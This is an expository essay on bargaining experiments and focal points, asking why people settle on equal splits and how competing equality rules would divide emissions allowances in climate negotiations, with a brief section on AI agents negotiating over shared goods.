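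Labels affected what replaced equal division. In four sessions the students had no labels, so they could not develop a rule about who should get more. No convention formed, and they averaged about 35 cents a round. In the other eight, half the students were permanently "row" players and half "column" players, although both had the same choices and payoffs. In five of these sessions, one side came to take 60 cents and leave the other 40, as expected from the models with visible groups. Students on the favoured side earned 6 to 14 cents more per round on average.

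The obviousness of equal shares may not be enough to sustain them. The even split stood out, and both players preferred it to failure, but it disappeared because one player could ask for more without risking much. A country that can still do tolerably well after asking for too much in a negotiation is in a similar position.

In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tried to create conventions. Twelve students at a time played a demand game for lottery tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance of $10. Player I could get up to 10 tickets, but player II could get only up to 5. The students switched between the two roles. They first played ten practice games against computerised opponents, whose demands moved gradually towards one of four divisions that theorists had recommended. Then they played 40 games against each other.

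| Division used in practice | Tickets for players I and II | Median demands at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gains | 4.1 and 4.1 | 6.4–7.2 and 3.4–3.6 |
| Equal fractions of each player's maximum (the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution) | 6.8 and 3.4 | 7.2–8.2 and 3.0–3.3 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash's solution) | 8.4 and 2.9 | 8.0–8.6 and 2.9–3.1 |
| Largest total (the utilitarian solution) | 9.9 and 2.1 | About 1.5 tickets away from the starting division, on average |

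After ten practice games, the students started near whichever of the four divisions they had been taught, though the utilitarian division was the hardest to teach. They then moved away from equal gains and the utilitarian division. The computer sometimes accepted demands that slightly exceeded the limit, and near equal gains player I could ask for noticeably more at little extra risk, while player II's risk rose much faster. So player I's demands gradually rose and player II's fell, until they reached a range of divisions where neither could gain more than a fraction of a penny by changing. But groups that had started at equal gains generally stopped at the end of that range nearest to it, so the precedent still had some effect.

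Binmore and colleagues wondered whether they had pushed the students towards this kind of calculation, because the screen showed how many tickets each demand could be expected to earn. They removed that indicator in some sessions that began at equal gains, and the students still moved away from equality.

After the last game, the students said what they thought would be a fair amount for each player. Groups that had ended with a higher demand for player I also called a higher amount fair for that player, almost exactly one for one. Among the 252 individual students, the last demand explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in what they called fair. They answered minutes after playing, by moving the same cursor they had used to make demands, so some may have just repeated their last demand. Still, if people had come with a fixed idea of a fair division, the groups should have given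 similar answers. Only 35 per cent said that people ought to "play fair" in such a situation. The rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had.

### Equal shares and equal gains

Learners might also settle on a different kind of equality. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018), the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf argues that people who learn from repeated bargains can come to see both equal shares and equal gains as focal, and that equal gains tends to prevail where the two differ. They differ whenever one side would do better than the other without a deal. In the earlier example, where only Ann had a fallback, worth $30, equal gains meant a 65/35 split rather than 50/50.

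A custom of equal gains may last longer than one of equal shares, partly because it always leaves both sides better off than they would be without a deal, provided there is anything to gain. Equal shares can leave one side worse off, which is why Ann would refuse an even split once her fallback reached $60. People who faced many bargains with different fallbacks would find that a habit of equal shares sometimes produced a split that one side would refuse.

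Binmore's students did abandon equal gains, but this doesn't settle the matter. Both players got nothing if they failed to agree, so equal gains and equal shares were the same division, and the students abandoned both at once. They also played the same problem repeatedly, so they didn't need a rule that would fit others.

If Vanderschraaf is right, learning makes negotiators in the climate talks less likely to settle on equal per capita shares. That rule divides the total by population, regardless of what each country could get by refusing to sign. Negotiators who had learned to equalise gains would give more to the countries that needed the treaty least.

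### What the models assume and what they explain

Part of the equality in the results comes from the models' assumptions. Axtell and colleagues assumed that both people had an equal claim to the resource, and they included exactly half among the three possible demands. In Young's original model, an even split emerges only if the two sides are alike in such things as how much they know about past bargains. A critic could say that the modellers have shown only that people in equal positions will come to divide things equally.

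*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* partly answers this by studying bargainers whose opportunities differ. The convention that lasts depends on the mistakes they make. If they err in any direction, they end up near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If they err only by demanding too much, they end up at Nash's solution. If, in addition, they make a mistake less often the more they would lose by it, they end up with equal gains. Equal gains can therefore become the convention without symmetry, but this result depends on an assumption about mistakes that would be very hard to check in diplomats.

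If the players are governments, these models, like Rubinstein's and Rasmusen's, leave out population, and demanding half each amounts to parity between countries. To get equal per capita shares, one has to suppose that individuals first learned to split things evenly among themselves and then extended the habit to countries by dividing shares in proportion to population. This is quite possible, but none of the models explains this extra step.

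Even a correct account of how the custom arose might not tell us what people mean by fairness today. Many would give a larger slice of cake to someone who was hungrier or had baked it, which a rule of always demanding half does not allow. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, points out that evolutionary models explain behaviour, which many different states of mind could produce. Someone who always asks for half may love equality, fear a quarrel or just do what is usual. Skyrms has replied that he claimed only to offer "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

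A more recent model, in Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, includes motives by having selfish people compete with fair-minded people, who dislike inequality. In one version, 10 units are at stake, and a fair-minded person values each outcome at her share minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares. Taking 7.5 and leaving 2.5 is worth 6.25 to her. Each pair bargains repeatedly and learns from experience, and whichever type earns more units on average becomes more common. The fair-minded type takes over from any starting mix that includes both types, because pairs differ in how quickly they learn to agree and in which agreements they reach.

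If real people acquired their dislike of inequality in this way, the dislike would be a genuine motive, even though it spread because it benefited those who had it. A delegate could then sincerely care about equal shares for reasons unrelated to whether anyone is entitled to them. Whether that origin discredits her view is a separate question.

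## Experiments that separate coordination from concern for fairness

Entitlement, concern for fairness and coordination could each explain an even split between two strangers in a laboratory. To separate these explanations, experimenters use methods such as taking away one player's power to refuse, which leaves nothing to coordinate, or making an equal split expensive.

Experimenters also add clues that carry no information about anyone's payoff, such as the position of an object on a screen. Isoni and colleagues explain in their survey that players may choose an even split because they like it, whereas hardly anyone prefers heads to tails. So if such a clue changes who gets the money, the players were probably using it to coordinate.

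### Dividing discs on a screen

The 2014 experiment by Isoni and colleagues came close to the situation Schelling had in mind, with open negotiation and a fixed deadline. Students at the University of East Anglia, 312 in all, worked in pairs to divide discs worth a few pounds each. The discs lay on a grid that also showed a "base" for each player. Players clicked on the discs they wanted, saw each other's claims at once, and could change their minds for 90 seconds. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither got anything. A disc was worth the same to both players wherever it lay, so the layout was only a cue for each player to take the discs nearest her own base.

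In the games below, every disc lay halfway between the bases, and the layout favoured nobody.

| Discs (£) | Best equal division | Most even division that wasted nothing | Pairs choosing equality | Pairs choosing the most even efficient division | Pairs who got nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 99–100% | 99–100% | 0–1% |
| 5, 1, 5 | 5/5, wasting £1 | 6/5 | 9.5% | 86.9% | 2.4% |
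| 4, 2, 4 | 4/4, wasting £2 | 6/4 | 15.5% | 76.2% | 8.3% |
| 4, 3, 4 | 4/4, wasting £3 | 7/4 | 7.1% | 78.6% | 14.3% |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5/5, wasting £5 | 10/5 | 6.0% | 76.2% | 17.9% |
| 3, 8 | none above zero | 8/3 | – | 77–79% | 19–21% |

When pairs had two £5 discs to divide, almost all split the money equally, and over 85 per cent of pairs did so within ten seconds. But when an equal split meant leaving a disc unclaimed, most pairs chose an unequal one, even if that disc was worth only £1.

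The results with discs of £4, £3 and £4 are evidence against the theory that people strongly dislike getting less than others. The player who got £4 in a £7/£4 split would also have got £4 under the equal division, so she could have held out for equality without asking for more money. Only 6 of the 84 pairs agreed on the equal division, while 66 settled on £7/£4.

Isoni and colleagues suggest that players tolerated the inequality because the rules gave both of them the same chance of the larger share. In an experiment they cite, by Herreiner and Puppe (2010), the two players had different opportunities. There, 22 of 48 pairs settled on 45 points each, although a split of 46 and 75 would have made both players better off. Another 19 pairs chose that unequal split. Countries' opportunities differ too, so Herreiner and Puppe's experiment, though smaller, may be the better guide to how delegates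 feel about unequal shares.

The layout made some difference to who got more. When a £6 disc lay near one player and a £5 disc near the other, 58 per cent of pairs in one set of sessions and 69 per cent in another gave each player the nearer disc. Slightly under half would have done so by chance. The favoured player earned on average 19p more than her partner in the first set and 42p more in the second. With discs of £8 and £3, the layout had no clear effect. Players also did not follow the layout when doing so meant more inequality than necessary. In three games it suggested a division such as 8/3 when the players could have had 6/5 or 5/5 without waste, and none of the 72 pairs in each game chose the suggested division.

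Schelling's argument about deadlines does not fit these results well, because the layout mostly affected pairs who agreed within the first minute. In pairs that took longer, each player was usually waiting for the other to give in. In one game with three £5 discs, 57 of 84 pairs had not agreed after a minute, and about 50 of the 57 players on each side were claiming exactly £10. When both players in a pair claimed £10, one had to back down before the deadline, and the layout no longer helped decide which.

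When the best available division was 8/3, between 19 and 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the layout and the session, left it too late to agree and got nothing. An obvious equal division therefore helps even players who don't care about equality, because it spares them the contest over who gets the larger share.

### Players who cannot talk

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that labels lost much of their power as soon as the players' interests differed slightly, even though the players couldn't communicate, which is when clues ought to matter most. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if their choices matched. Isoni and colleagues report that 76 per cent chose X when a match paid both players $5. At that rate, two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time.

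The experimenters then paid one player $5.10 for matching on X and the other player $5.10 for matching on Y, with $5 for the partner in each case. Now only 52 per cent chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, which is worse than tossing coins. Larger differences of $1 and $5 gave matching rates of 46 and 47 per cent. A ten-cent inequality is unlikely to have bothered anyone much. The players seem to have started guessing how their partners would respond to it. Those who would be paid more for matching on X chose it less often than those who would be paid less, so many pairs failed to match because both players tried to give way.

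The 44 people who answered Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle now look unusually good at coordinating.

Isoni and colleagues thought that choosing between X and Y might not feel like bargaining, so in 2013 they ran a silent version of the game with discs. When the discs were worth £6 and £5, more than three-quarters of players claimed the one nearer their base. When the discs were worth £10 and £1, 66 per cent of players on one side and 52 per cent on the other did so, and the layout no longer produced a statistically significant improvement in players' earnings.

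Real negotiators seldom know exactly what an agreement is worth to the other side, and this might make them less concerned about who gains more. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, tested this with 118 people. When both discs were worth £10 to both players, two players drawn at random would avoid a clash 80 per cent of the time. When both players preferred the same disc, they would avoid a clash 58 per cent of the time if it was worth £11 rather than £10, and 52 per cent of the time if the difference was much larger. Letting players see only their own values did not help (52 per cent with the small difference and 51 per cent with the large one). Hiding all the values helped somewhat (64 and 62 per cent). A delegate who knows her own country's interests but must guess the others' is in much the same position as the players who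 saw only their own values.

A later experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the effect of unequal results from the effect of disagreement about who should get more. Their pizza night game is named after a couple who have to meet for dinner at one of two pizza places without being able to talk. The wife will enjoy the meal more than her husband at either place, so the result is bound to be unequal, but they have no reason to disagree about where to go. Players coordinated better in this game than when each preferred a different meeting place, even if one of them got 17 and the other only 4. Inequality alone reduced coordination somewhat, but most of the reduction came from conflict over who would get more.

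Equal division is especially useful to people who must coordinate without talking. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden in which two players had to choose the same division from 10/9, 9/10 and 9/9. Although 9/9 wasted a unit and gave neither player more than the other options did, 69 per cent chose it. When 9/8 replaced 9/9, only 5.6 per cent chose 9/8, so being the odd one out was not enough to make an option popular.

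Players in the game with discs of £5, £1 and £5 faced nearly the same choice as the silent players, between 6/5, 5/6 and 5/5, but they could negotiate. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs chose the equal split. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in other ways, but a taste for equality should not disappear because people can talk to each other. More likely, the silent players needed the equal split to coordinate, while the others could agree on who would get the extra pound.

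### What people will give up for equality

In the disc games, equality always either required no sacrifice or left neither player better off. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) tested the cases in between. Its 112 student participants were matched in changing pairs. Each pair had two minutes to agree on one of two or three contracts, could chat freely in a chat window, and got nothing if they failed to agree. Payoffs were in points, with 20 points worth £1.

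In the games below, players could choose an equal contract or one that gave 40 points to one player and 120 to the other. Sometimes either player could get the 120 points, and sometimes only one particular player could.

| Equal contract | Points the pair lost by choosing it | Pairs choosing it when either could get 120 | Pairs choosing it when only one could get 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80/80 | 0 | 95% | 93% |
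| 70/70 | 20 | 83% | 91% |
| 60/60 | 40 | 79% | 64% |
| 50/50 | 60 | 46% | 32% |
| 40/40 | 80 | 4% | 5% |
| 30/30 | 100 | 7% | 0% |

The gradual decline to 50/50 is what we should expect if people care about fairness to different degrees. If they had only been looking for the most conspicuous contract, a sudden change would have been more likely, though people can also differ in what they find conspicuous.

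The share of pairs choosing equality drops sharply between 50/50 and 40/40. At 50/50, the player who would otherwise have got 40 gains 10 points from equality. At 40/40 she gains no points, and the only change for her is that her partner no longer earns more than she does. Very few pairs chose equality in that case, so much of the earlier support for equal contracts probably came from players who would have earned less without them.

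But the students were not simply selfish. When the choice was between 50/50 and a contract giving 40 to one particular player and 240 to the other, 61 per cent of pairs took the unequal contract. In those pairs, the player who got 40 gave up 50p so that a stranger could have another £9.50. A player who was selfish or disliked inequality would have insisted on 50/50. The players who accepted 40 seem to have cared about the total, or about what their partners stood to gain.

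On average, pairs chose the equal contract more often when there were two unequal contracts (40 per cent) than when there was one (35 per cent). Adding a contract that favours the other player makes 50/50 the middle option without changing how fair it is. Equality then gains some support as a compromise, as the coordination explanation would predict.

The chats show that players also resolved the conflict by giving each other equal chances instead of equal shares. In a quarter of the games with two unequal contracts, they used rock-paper-scissors to decide who would get more, and they almost always respected the result. They hardly ever did this when only one player could come out ahead, although rock-paper-scissors could have settled that dispute too. Players mentioned fairness in 25 per cent of the bargains that ended in equality and 11 per cent of those that ended in inequality, but people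 can appeal to fairness sincerely or because it helps them win.

### Gifts that nobody can refuse

The clearest evidence that people care about fairness comes from games in which they have nothing to coordinate. In ultimatum games, responders often reject offers below 20 per cent of the money. A responder who turns down $1 out of $10 gives up a dollar and cannot hope for a better offer, since the game is over. She may be angry at the proposer or dislike the inequality, but she isn't trying to reach an agreement. Proposers' offers, which often average 40 to 50 per cent, are weaker evidence because a selfish proposer who feared rejection might offer as much.

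In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has to accept the result, so the divider has no reason to fear rejection. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) reports that 20 to 30 per cent of dictators typically still give away exactly half. It also mentions an experiment in which 15 to 30 per cent of people kept to equal division however much it cost them. These people behaved as if they believed the other player was entitled to an equal share, though they may have had other reasons.

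Caring about fairness does not by itself explain why so many dictators give *exactly* half. Suppose a dictator gives away a fraction x of the money, and her satisfaction is

(1 − x) − t(½ − x)²,

where the first part is the money she keeps, the second is her discomfort at an unfair division, and t measures how much fairness matters to her. She does best by giving ½ − 1/(2t), or nothing if that is negative. If t is 10 she gives 45 per cent, and if t is 50 she gives 49 per cent. However fair-minded she is, she keeps slightly more than half, because a tiny departure from equality causes her almost no discomfort. Andreoni and Bernheim prove this for any smooth measure of satisfaction of this general kind. In real experiments, though, many people give exactly half and few give slightly less.

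Their explanation is that people also want others to see them as fair. A dictator who gives 49 per cent looks a little less fair-minded than one who gives 50, so dictators who care enough about their reputation give exactly half. This also explains why dictators give less when they are anonymous and divide equally much more often when they face the recipient.

To test this, Andreoni and Bernheim ran a version of the dictator game in which chance sometimes overruled the dictator and imposed an ungenerous gift. The recipient could not tell whether chance or the dictator had chosen it. As their model predicted, when chance intervened more often, fewer dictators gave half and more gave exactly the amount that chance might have imposed. Some of those who had seemed to care about fairness were apparently content to be unfair when they could hide it.

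If people share equally to protect their reputation, coordination is also part of the explanation. Giving half signals fairness only if observers see it that way, and Andreoni and Bernheim suggest that the conspicuousness of 50–50 may help them see it. Diplomats negotiate before a large audience, so a government may support equal shares because it wants others to think it fair, even if it would accept more in private.

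### Contributions, earned claims and bargaining power

An even split is less obvious when the players contribute different amounts. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992) dealt two players four cards each from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, so the players usually had to pool them, and each then wrote down a claim without talking to the other. Isoni and colleagues report that when both players had two aces, 95 per cent claimed £5. Only about half did so when one player had three aces and the other had one. A third of the players with one ace claimed £2.50, in proportion to their share of the aces. Those with three aces were more cautious, with 12 per cent claiming £7.50 and 24 per cent claiming £6.

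Nobody had earned an ace, so these players were probably using the cards as a clue, although some may have felt that the owner of three aces deserved more. Gächter and Riedl (2005) studied earned claims, using performance in a general knowledge quiz to give one player what they called a "moral property right" to a larger share. According to Isoni and colleagues, 18.2 per cent of negotiations in this experiment ended without agreement. With two £5 discs and no such claims, almost all negotiations ended in agreement, but the procedures differed too much for a close comparison. An earned claim may make agreement harder, because the winner can defend a larger share as fair while the loser can still defend an equal one.

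Concern for fairness need not favour equality when people have earned what is being divided. Andreoni and Bernheim accept that their model treats 50–50 as the fair division only because the players see themselves as equally deserving, and that people may apply another standard to earned money. Countries that built their industries on burning coal, and countries whose emissions stayed low because they were poor, can both argue that their situation differs from that of two strangers who have just been given £10.

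People may still split evenly when differences in bargaining power are small or easy to disregard. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen asked pairs to divide a dollar under a rule that one player could not receive more than 60 cents. According to Galeotti and colleagues, the pairs still divided it equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would have given the restricted player 37.5 cents. But the rule only limited what she could win and did not make her partner any better off without a deal, so her partner had no new reason to refuse half.

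A better fallback gives a player a reason to hold out for more, and it can also be a clue to which outcome to choose. Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game in which two players had to make matching choices without talking. One match gave 600 points to the row player and 200 to the column player, and the other did the reverse. Isoni and colleagues report that players reached the row player's preferred result in 19 per cent of cases. When the row player could first opt out, giving both players 100 points, that rose to 63 per cent. Opting out was worse for her than either match, so she could not use it as a threat. Having the option seems to have been enough to make her the obvious player to favour.

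In the voting games of Agranov and colleagues, where fallbacks had real value, most proposers took advantage of the weaker player if they could easily see who that was. Together, these studies suggest that an even split can persist despite differences in power if the players overlook them or treat them as irrelevant. In climate talks, a large country that could manage without a treaty benefits both because it can credibly threaten to stay out and because everyone knows this.

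### Equal splits between AI agents

AI negotiators can also use equal division as a shortcut. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of AI agents share limited supplies of goods such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects that needed different mixtures of these goods, and each could send up to five messages before choosing what to take. If together they took more of any good than was available, neither earned any points. The experiment used three models, none of them a flagship, and included 720 games of four rounds each.

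The agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and in 48.8 per cent of those rounds they missed the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call this "perfunctory fairness" and think the agents were avoiding the work of finding out what each of them needed. However, the agents also missed the best result in about 48 per cent of all rounds, averaged over the different pairings, so equal splits did about as well as their other requests.

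Games in which both agents could see each other's projects from the start provide better evidence that equal splits were a shortcut. For the one pair of models that played this version, the share of rounds with an equal but inferior split fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent. If the agents had a fixed preference for equality, this information would not have made such a difference. Human negotiators may likewise propose equal shares partly because they know too little about one another to propose anything better.

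### From two students to a conference of states

These experiments suggest only rough limits on how many even splits each explanation accounts for. Almost everyone splits £10 equally when the other person can refuse, while 20 to 30 per cent give exactly half when she can't. If students at different universities are at all comparable, most people who agree to an even split do so for strategic reasons, either because they expect the other person to insist on half or because they see no other division that both would accept. Concern for fairness may account for about a quarter of even splits, and part of that is concern for reputation. Fairness also has an indirect influence, because selfish people offer more when they fear that others will reject an unfair offer.

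Players showed little sign of believing they were entitled to equal shares. When 56 pairs had to choose between 30 points each and a contract that gave 40 to one player and 120 to the other, all of them chose the unequal contract. But the experimenter gave them the money, and people who would never claim a right to half of it might still believe that everyone has an equal right to the atmosphere. The experiments are therefore much weaker evidence about this explanation than about the other two.

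Some differences between students and states should make states more likely to choose equality. Galeotti and colleagues did not let their players pay one another. If they had, a pair could have taken the 40/120 contract and transferred 40 points, leaving both with 80. Countries can make such payments, for example by trading emission rights, so equal per capita shares need not create waste the way leaving a disc on the table does. The finding that people abandon wasteful equality is therefore weaker evidence against these shares than it first appears. Delegations also decide as groups, and Sitzia and Zheng (2019) found that two-person teams followed the conspicuous option more often than individuals did, especially when the options differed little in money.

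Other differences make agreement on equality harder in international talks. The students had little reason to disagree about which division was conspicuous, but people from different countries may respond to different clues. Jackson and Xing (2014) had Americans and Indians play a coordination game with one equal option and two unequal ones. Indians were more likely to follow a prompt towards an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards the equal one. Most of the students were also dividing new money, whereas a limit on emissions takes away something that countries already use. A government that has to give up two-thirds of its emissions may not see an equal division as an even split.

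Like the models of how conventions form, these experiments leave out population. The two sides always had the same number of people, so the players never faced the choice that delegates do between parity and equal per capita shares.

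## When several divisions are all equal

If two people with nothing have $30 to divide, $15 each looks like the only fair split. But if one of them already has $10, two different divisions could be called equal. Each person could take $15, or the richer one could take $10 and the poorer one $20, so that both end up with $20. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, use this example to show that equality always means equality in some particular respect. They expect the richer person to argue for equal shares of the $30 and the poorer one to argue for equal final amounts.

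Countries that want to divide a global limit equally have to decide whether to treat persons, states or present users as equals, and whether to give them equal allowances or require equal cuts or equal costs. Several of the resulting divisions are simple enough to be focal points, and they can give the same country very different shares.

### Five rules applied to three countries

Equal per capita shares divide the cap in proportion to population. The equal-percentage rule divides it in proportion to present use, and parity needs only a list of countries:

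equal-percentage share = cap × country's present use ÷ total present use

parity share = cap ÷ number of countries.

Other rules equalise what countries pay. Lange and colleagues define two of these for a treaty under which countries can trade emission allowances. A country's cost is what it spends on its own cuts, plus what it pays for extra allowances or minus what it earns by selling spare ones:

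cost = spending on own cuts + price × (emissions after cuts − allowance).

The polluter-pays rule makes cost equal relative to emissions, so a country with 10 per cent of emissions bears 10 per cent of the total cost. The ability-to-pay rule makes cost equal relative to income, so a country with 10 per cent of income bears 10 per cent of the cost. In both cases the negotiators work backwards from the cost to the allowance:

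allowance = emissions after cuts − (cost the country should bear − spending on own cuts) ÷ price.

Suppose countries A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 million people. They now emit 600, 300 and 100 units, and they have agreed to a combined cap of 800. A earns 50 per cent of their combined income, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Suppose also that cutting a unit costs the same everywhere, which keeps the cost rules simple.

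| Rule | What is equal | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal per capita shares | Allowance per person | 80 | 240 | 480 |
| Equal-percentage rule | Percentage cut in present use | 480 | 240 | 80 |
| Parity | Allowance per country | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Polluter pays | Cost per unit emitted | 480 | 240 | 80 |
| Ability to pay | Cost per dollar of income | 500 | 240 | 60 |

A gets six times as much under the equal-percentage rule as under equal per capita shares, and the reverse is true for C. B has 30 per cent of the people, the emissions and the income, so it gets 240 units under every rule except parity. It therefore has no stake in which of the two rules A and C choose, but it would do best under parity, which divides the cap equally among the three.

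Parity depends on where the borders are. If C split into two countries, each of the four countries would get 200 units, and the two new ones would have 400 between them instead of C's 267. The split would not change anyone's share under a rule based on population or present use.

The ability-to-pay rule is the best one for A, even though A is the richest country. A has half the income but 60 per cent of the emissions, so it gives up less when cuts are divided by income than when they are divided by emissions. This result depends on those shares. If A earned 70 per cent of the income, it would have to give up 140 units instead of 100, and would keep 460.

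In this example the polluter-pays rule gives the same result as an equal percentage cut, but only because cuts cost the same everywhere. Suppose C could cut 50 units for $4 each while all other cuts cost $10, which is also the price of an allowance. C would then make those cheap cuts and A would make the other 150. Under the polluter-pays rule, C's allowance would fall from 80 units to 53, and A's would rise to 498. Because a country gets a smaller allowance under this rule if its cuts are cheap, governments have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Both cost rules therefore depend on estimates that the parties are likely to dispute, so these rules are worse candidates for a focal point than one based on published counts of people or emissions.

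The result of an equal division also depends on whether the countries see themselves as dividing the 800 units they may still use or the 200 they must give up. If they divided the cut equally per person, A would give up 20 units, B 60 and C 120. C emits only 100, so it would have to stop emitting altogether and would still owe 20. Equality per person would then suit A, the heaviest user, best. If the talks only divide a cut of 200 and no country's emissions may rise, A keeps at least 400 units, five times its equal per capita share of the 800.

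### Tickets, chips and dollars

In Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen's 1975 experiment, pairs dividing a dollar split it evenly, even when one player could not have more than 60 cents. In another part of the experiment, ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one player and 2 cents to the other. An equal split of the chips would have earned them 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth less, so that both earned 40 cents. Roth and Malouf (1982) point out in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that these players sat face to face and knew what the chips were worth to each other.

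In an earlier experiment, published in 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets instead. A player with 40 tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes could differ. The players could exchange messages and proposals anonymously through computer terminals, and neither could win anything unless they agreed on a division.

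This design suits a test of Nash's solution because each player can end up with only two amounts, the prize or nothing. However much a player fears risk, she simply wants as many tickets as she can get. The sizes of the prizes should not affect the division. If the prizes are $20 and $5 and the first player gets x tickets, the product of their expected winnings is

(20 × x/100) × (5 × (100 − x)/100) = 0.01 × x × (100 − x),

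which is largest when x is 50. Different prizes would change the 0.01 but not the answer. It should not matter either whether the players know each other's prizes.

When both prizes were $1, the players split the tickets 50/50. When one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75, the eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize still divided the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average, but the results clustered near 50/50 and near 75/25. The 75/25 division gives both players the same expected winnings.

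A possible explanation is that knowing both prizes gave players something new to argue about. To test this, Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan stated the prizes in chips that players could exchange for money. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes the crucial condition, in which players knew how many chips their opponent could win but not what those chips were worth. A player with the smaller chip prize could have demanded more tickets, as players with small money prizes had done. But agreements stayed close to 50/50, as they did when players knew nothing about each other's prizes. When players also knew what the chips were worth, agreements again moved towards equal money. Players evidently saw unequal money, but not unequal chips, as a reason to depart from 50/50.

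Players could still settle on equal chips when they had nothing better to equalise. In Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment, pairs divided chips directly, without lottery tickets. In some games a chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. Pairs who knew this mostly ended up at equal chips, equal money or somewhere in between. When each player knew only what a chip was worth to her, they divided the chips about equally, even when the rules let one player have up to 150 chips and the other only 75, so that each extra chip for the second player meant two fewer for the first. Nash's solution would have given the first player 37.5 more chips than the second, but the actual gap averaged between 2 and 7.3.

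Crawford summarises these results as an order of preference among equal divisions, with equal money first, then equal tickets and then equal chips. Players used the most relevant division that their shared knowledge allowed.

### Who has to know

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge mattered. One player in each pair could win $20 and the other $5. Splitting the 100 lottery tickets equally would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50. To equalise their expected winnings at $4 each, they had to give 20 tickets to the $20 player and 80 to the $5 player.

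The experiment had eight conditions. Every player knew her own prize. Either both players also knew the other's prize, or only the $20 player did, or only the $5 player did, or neither did. The instructions told both players in half of the pairs who knew what, and told players in the other half only that the opponent might or might not know both prizes.

Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that the second cluster of agreements, at 20/80, appeared only in the four conditions in which the $5 player knew both prizes. In the other four conditions, agreements formed a single cluster at 50/50. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made little difference to this pattern.

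The players' behavior is evidence against the idea that they were mainly trying to be fair. In two of the conditions, the $20 player knew that an even split of the tickets would give her four times as much as her opponent, but her opponent did not. A fair-minded player could have revealed this and offered more tickets. According to Crawford, most of the $20 players refused to reveal their prize, even when their opponents knew they were holding something back. Many of the $5 players complained in their messages that the treatment seemed unfair, but most settled for 50/50. Crawford thinks they settled to avoid the risk of no agreement, since 50/50 was the only equal division that both players could identify together.

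A second equal division made agreement harder. Disagreement was most frequent, at 33 per cent, when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player knew only her own, but the $5 player did not know that the $20 player lacked this information. A $20 player might honestly doubt that her opponent's prize was only $5, and the $5 player could not tell whether she was bluffing. Across the three experiments with lottery tickets, between 8 and 33 per cent of bargains failed. Failures were most common when both players knew enough to propose more than one equal division, or when they were unsure what the other knew.

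The demand game shows why two focal points can be worse than one. Suppose the $20 player demands either 50 tickets or 20, and the $5 player demands either 80 or 50. If each demands the larger number, expecting the other to give way, their claims total 130 tickets and both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the $20 player demands 50 three times in eight and the $5 player demands 80 three times in five. They fail to agree 22.5 per cent of the time, although both would have done better under either equal division than with no agreement. Roth proposed an explanation of this kind for the disagreements, and it fitted the early results fairly well, but Crawford notes that a more comprehensive experiment later counted against it.

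Knowing more did not make the $5 players better off on average. In the conditions where players were unsure what their opponents knew, those who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement, but they reached it less often, which offset the gain. A country that discovers an equal division more favourable to itself could likewise get better terms but a lower chance of agreement, leaving it no better off on average.

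Governments bargaining over emissions are like players who both know both prizes. Anyone can look up each country's population, emissions and national income, so no government can keep a rival kind of equality out of the talks by withholding the figures. The experiments suggest that such talks will produce two or more clusters of proposals, some compromises between them, and a substantial risk of failure. In the example of A, B and C, a compromise halfway between equal per capita shares and the equal-percentage rule would give A and C 280 units each and B 240.

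### The unit people are asked about

Roth's players had something to gain from choosing one kind of equality over another, but people with nothing at stake also judge fairness differently depending on how the question is worded. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Richard Harris and Mark Joyce, published as *What's Fair? It Depends on How You Phrase the Question*, people considered business partners who had brought in different amounts of money and had expenses to share. When asked to divide the profits, people tended to give the partners equal profits. When asked to divide the expenses, many charged the partners equally, which left them with unequal profits.

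For example, suppose one partner brought in $70 and the other $30, and the business had expenses of $40. If they share the expenses equally, they keep $50 and $10. For each to keep $30, the first partner would have to pay all of the expenses. Someone who approves of both equal expenses and equal profits contradicts herself, but she may not notice if she is asked about only one of them.

*Biases in choices about fairness* links this work to the "equality heuristic", the idea that a desire for equal outcomes guides people in many settings. That desire may be durable, but Harris and Joyce's result suggests that people often apply it to whatever they have been asked to divide.

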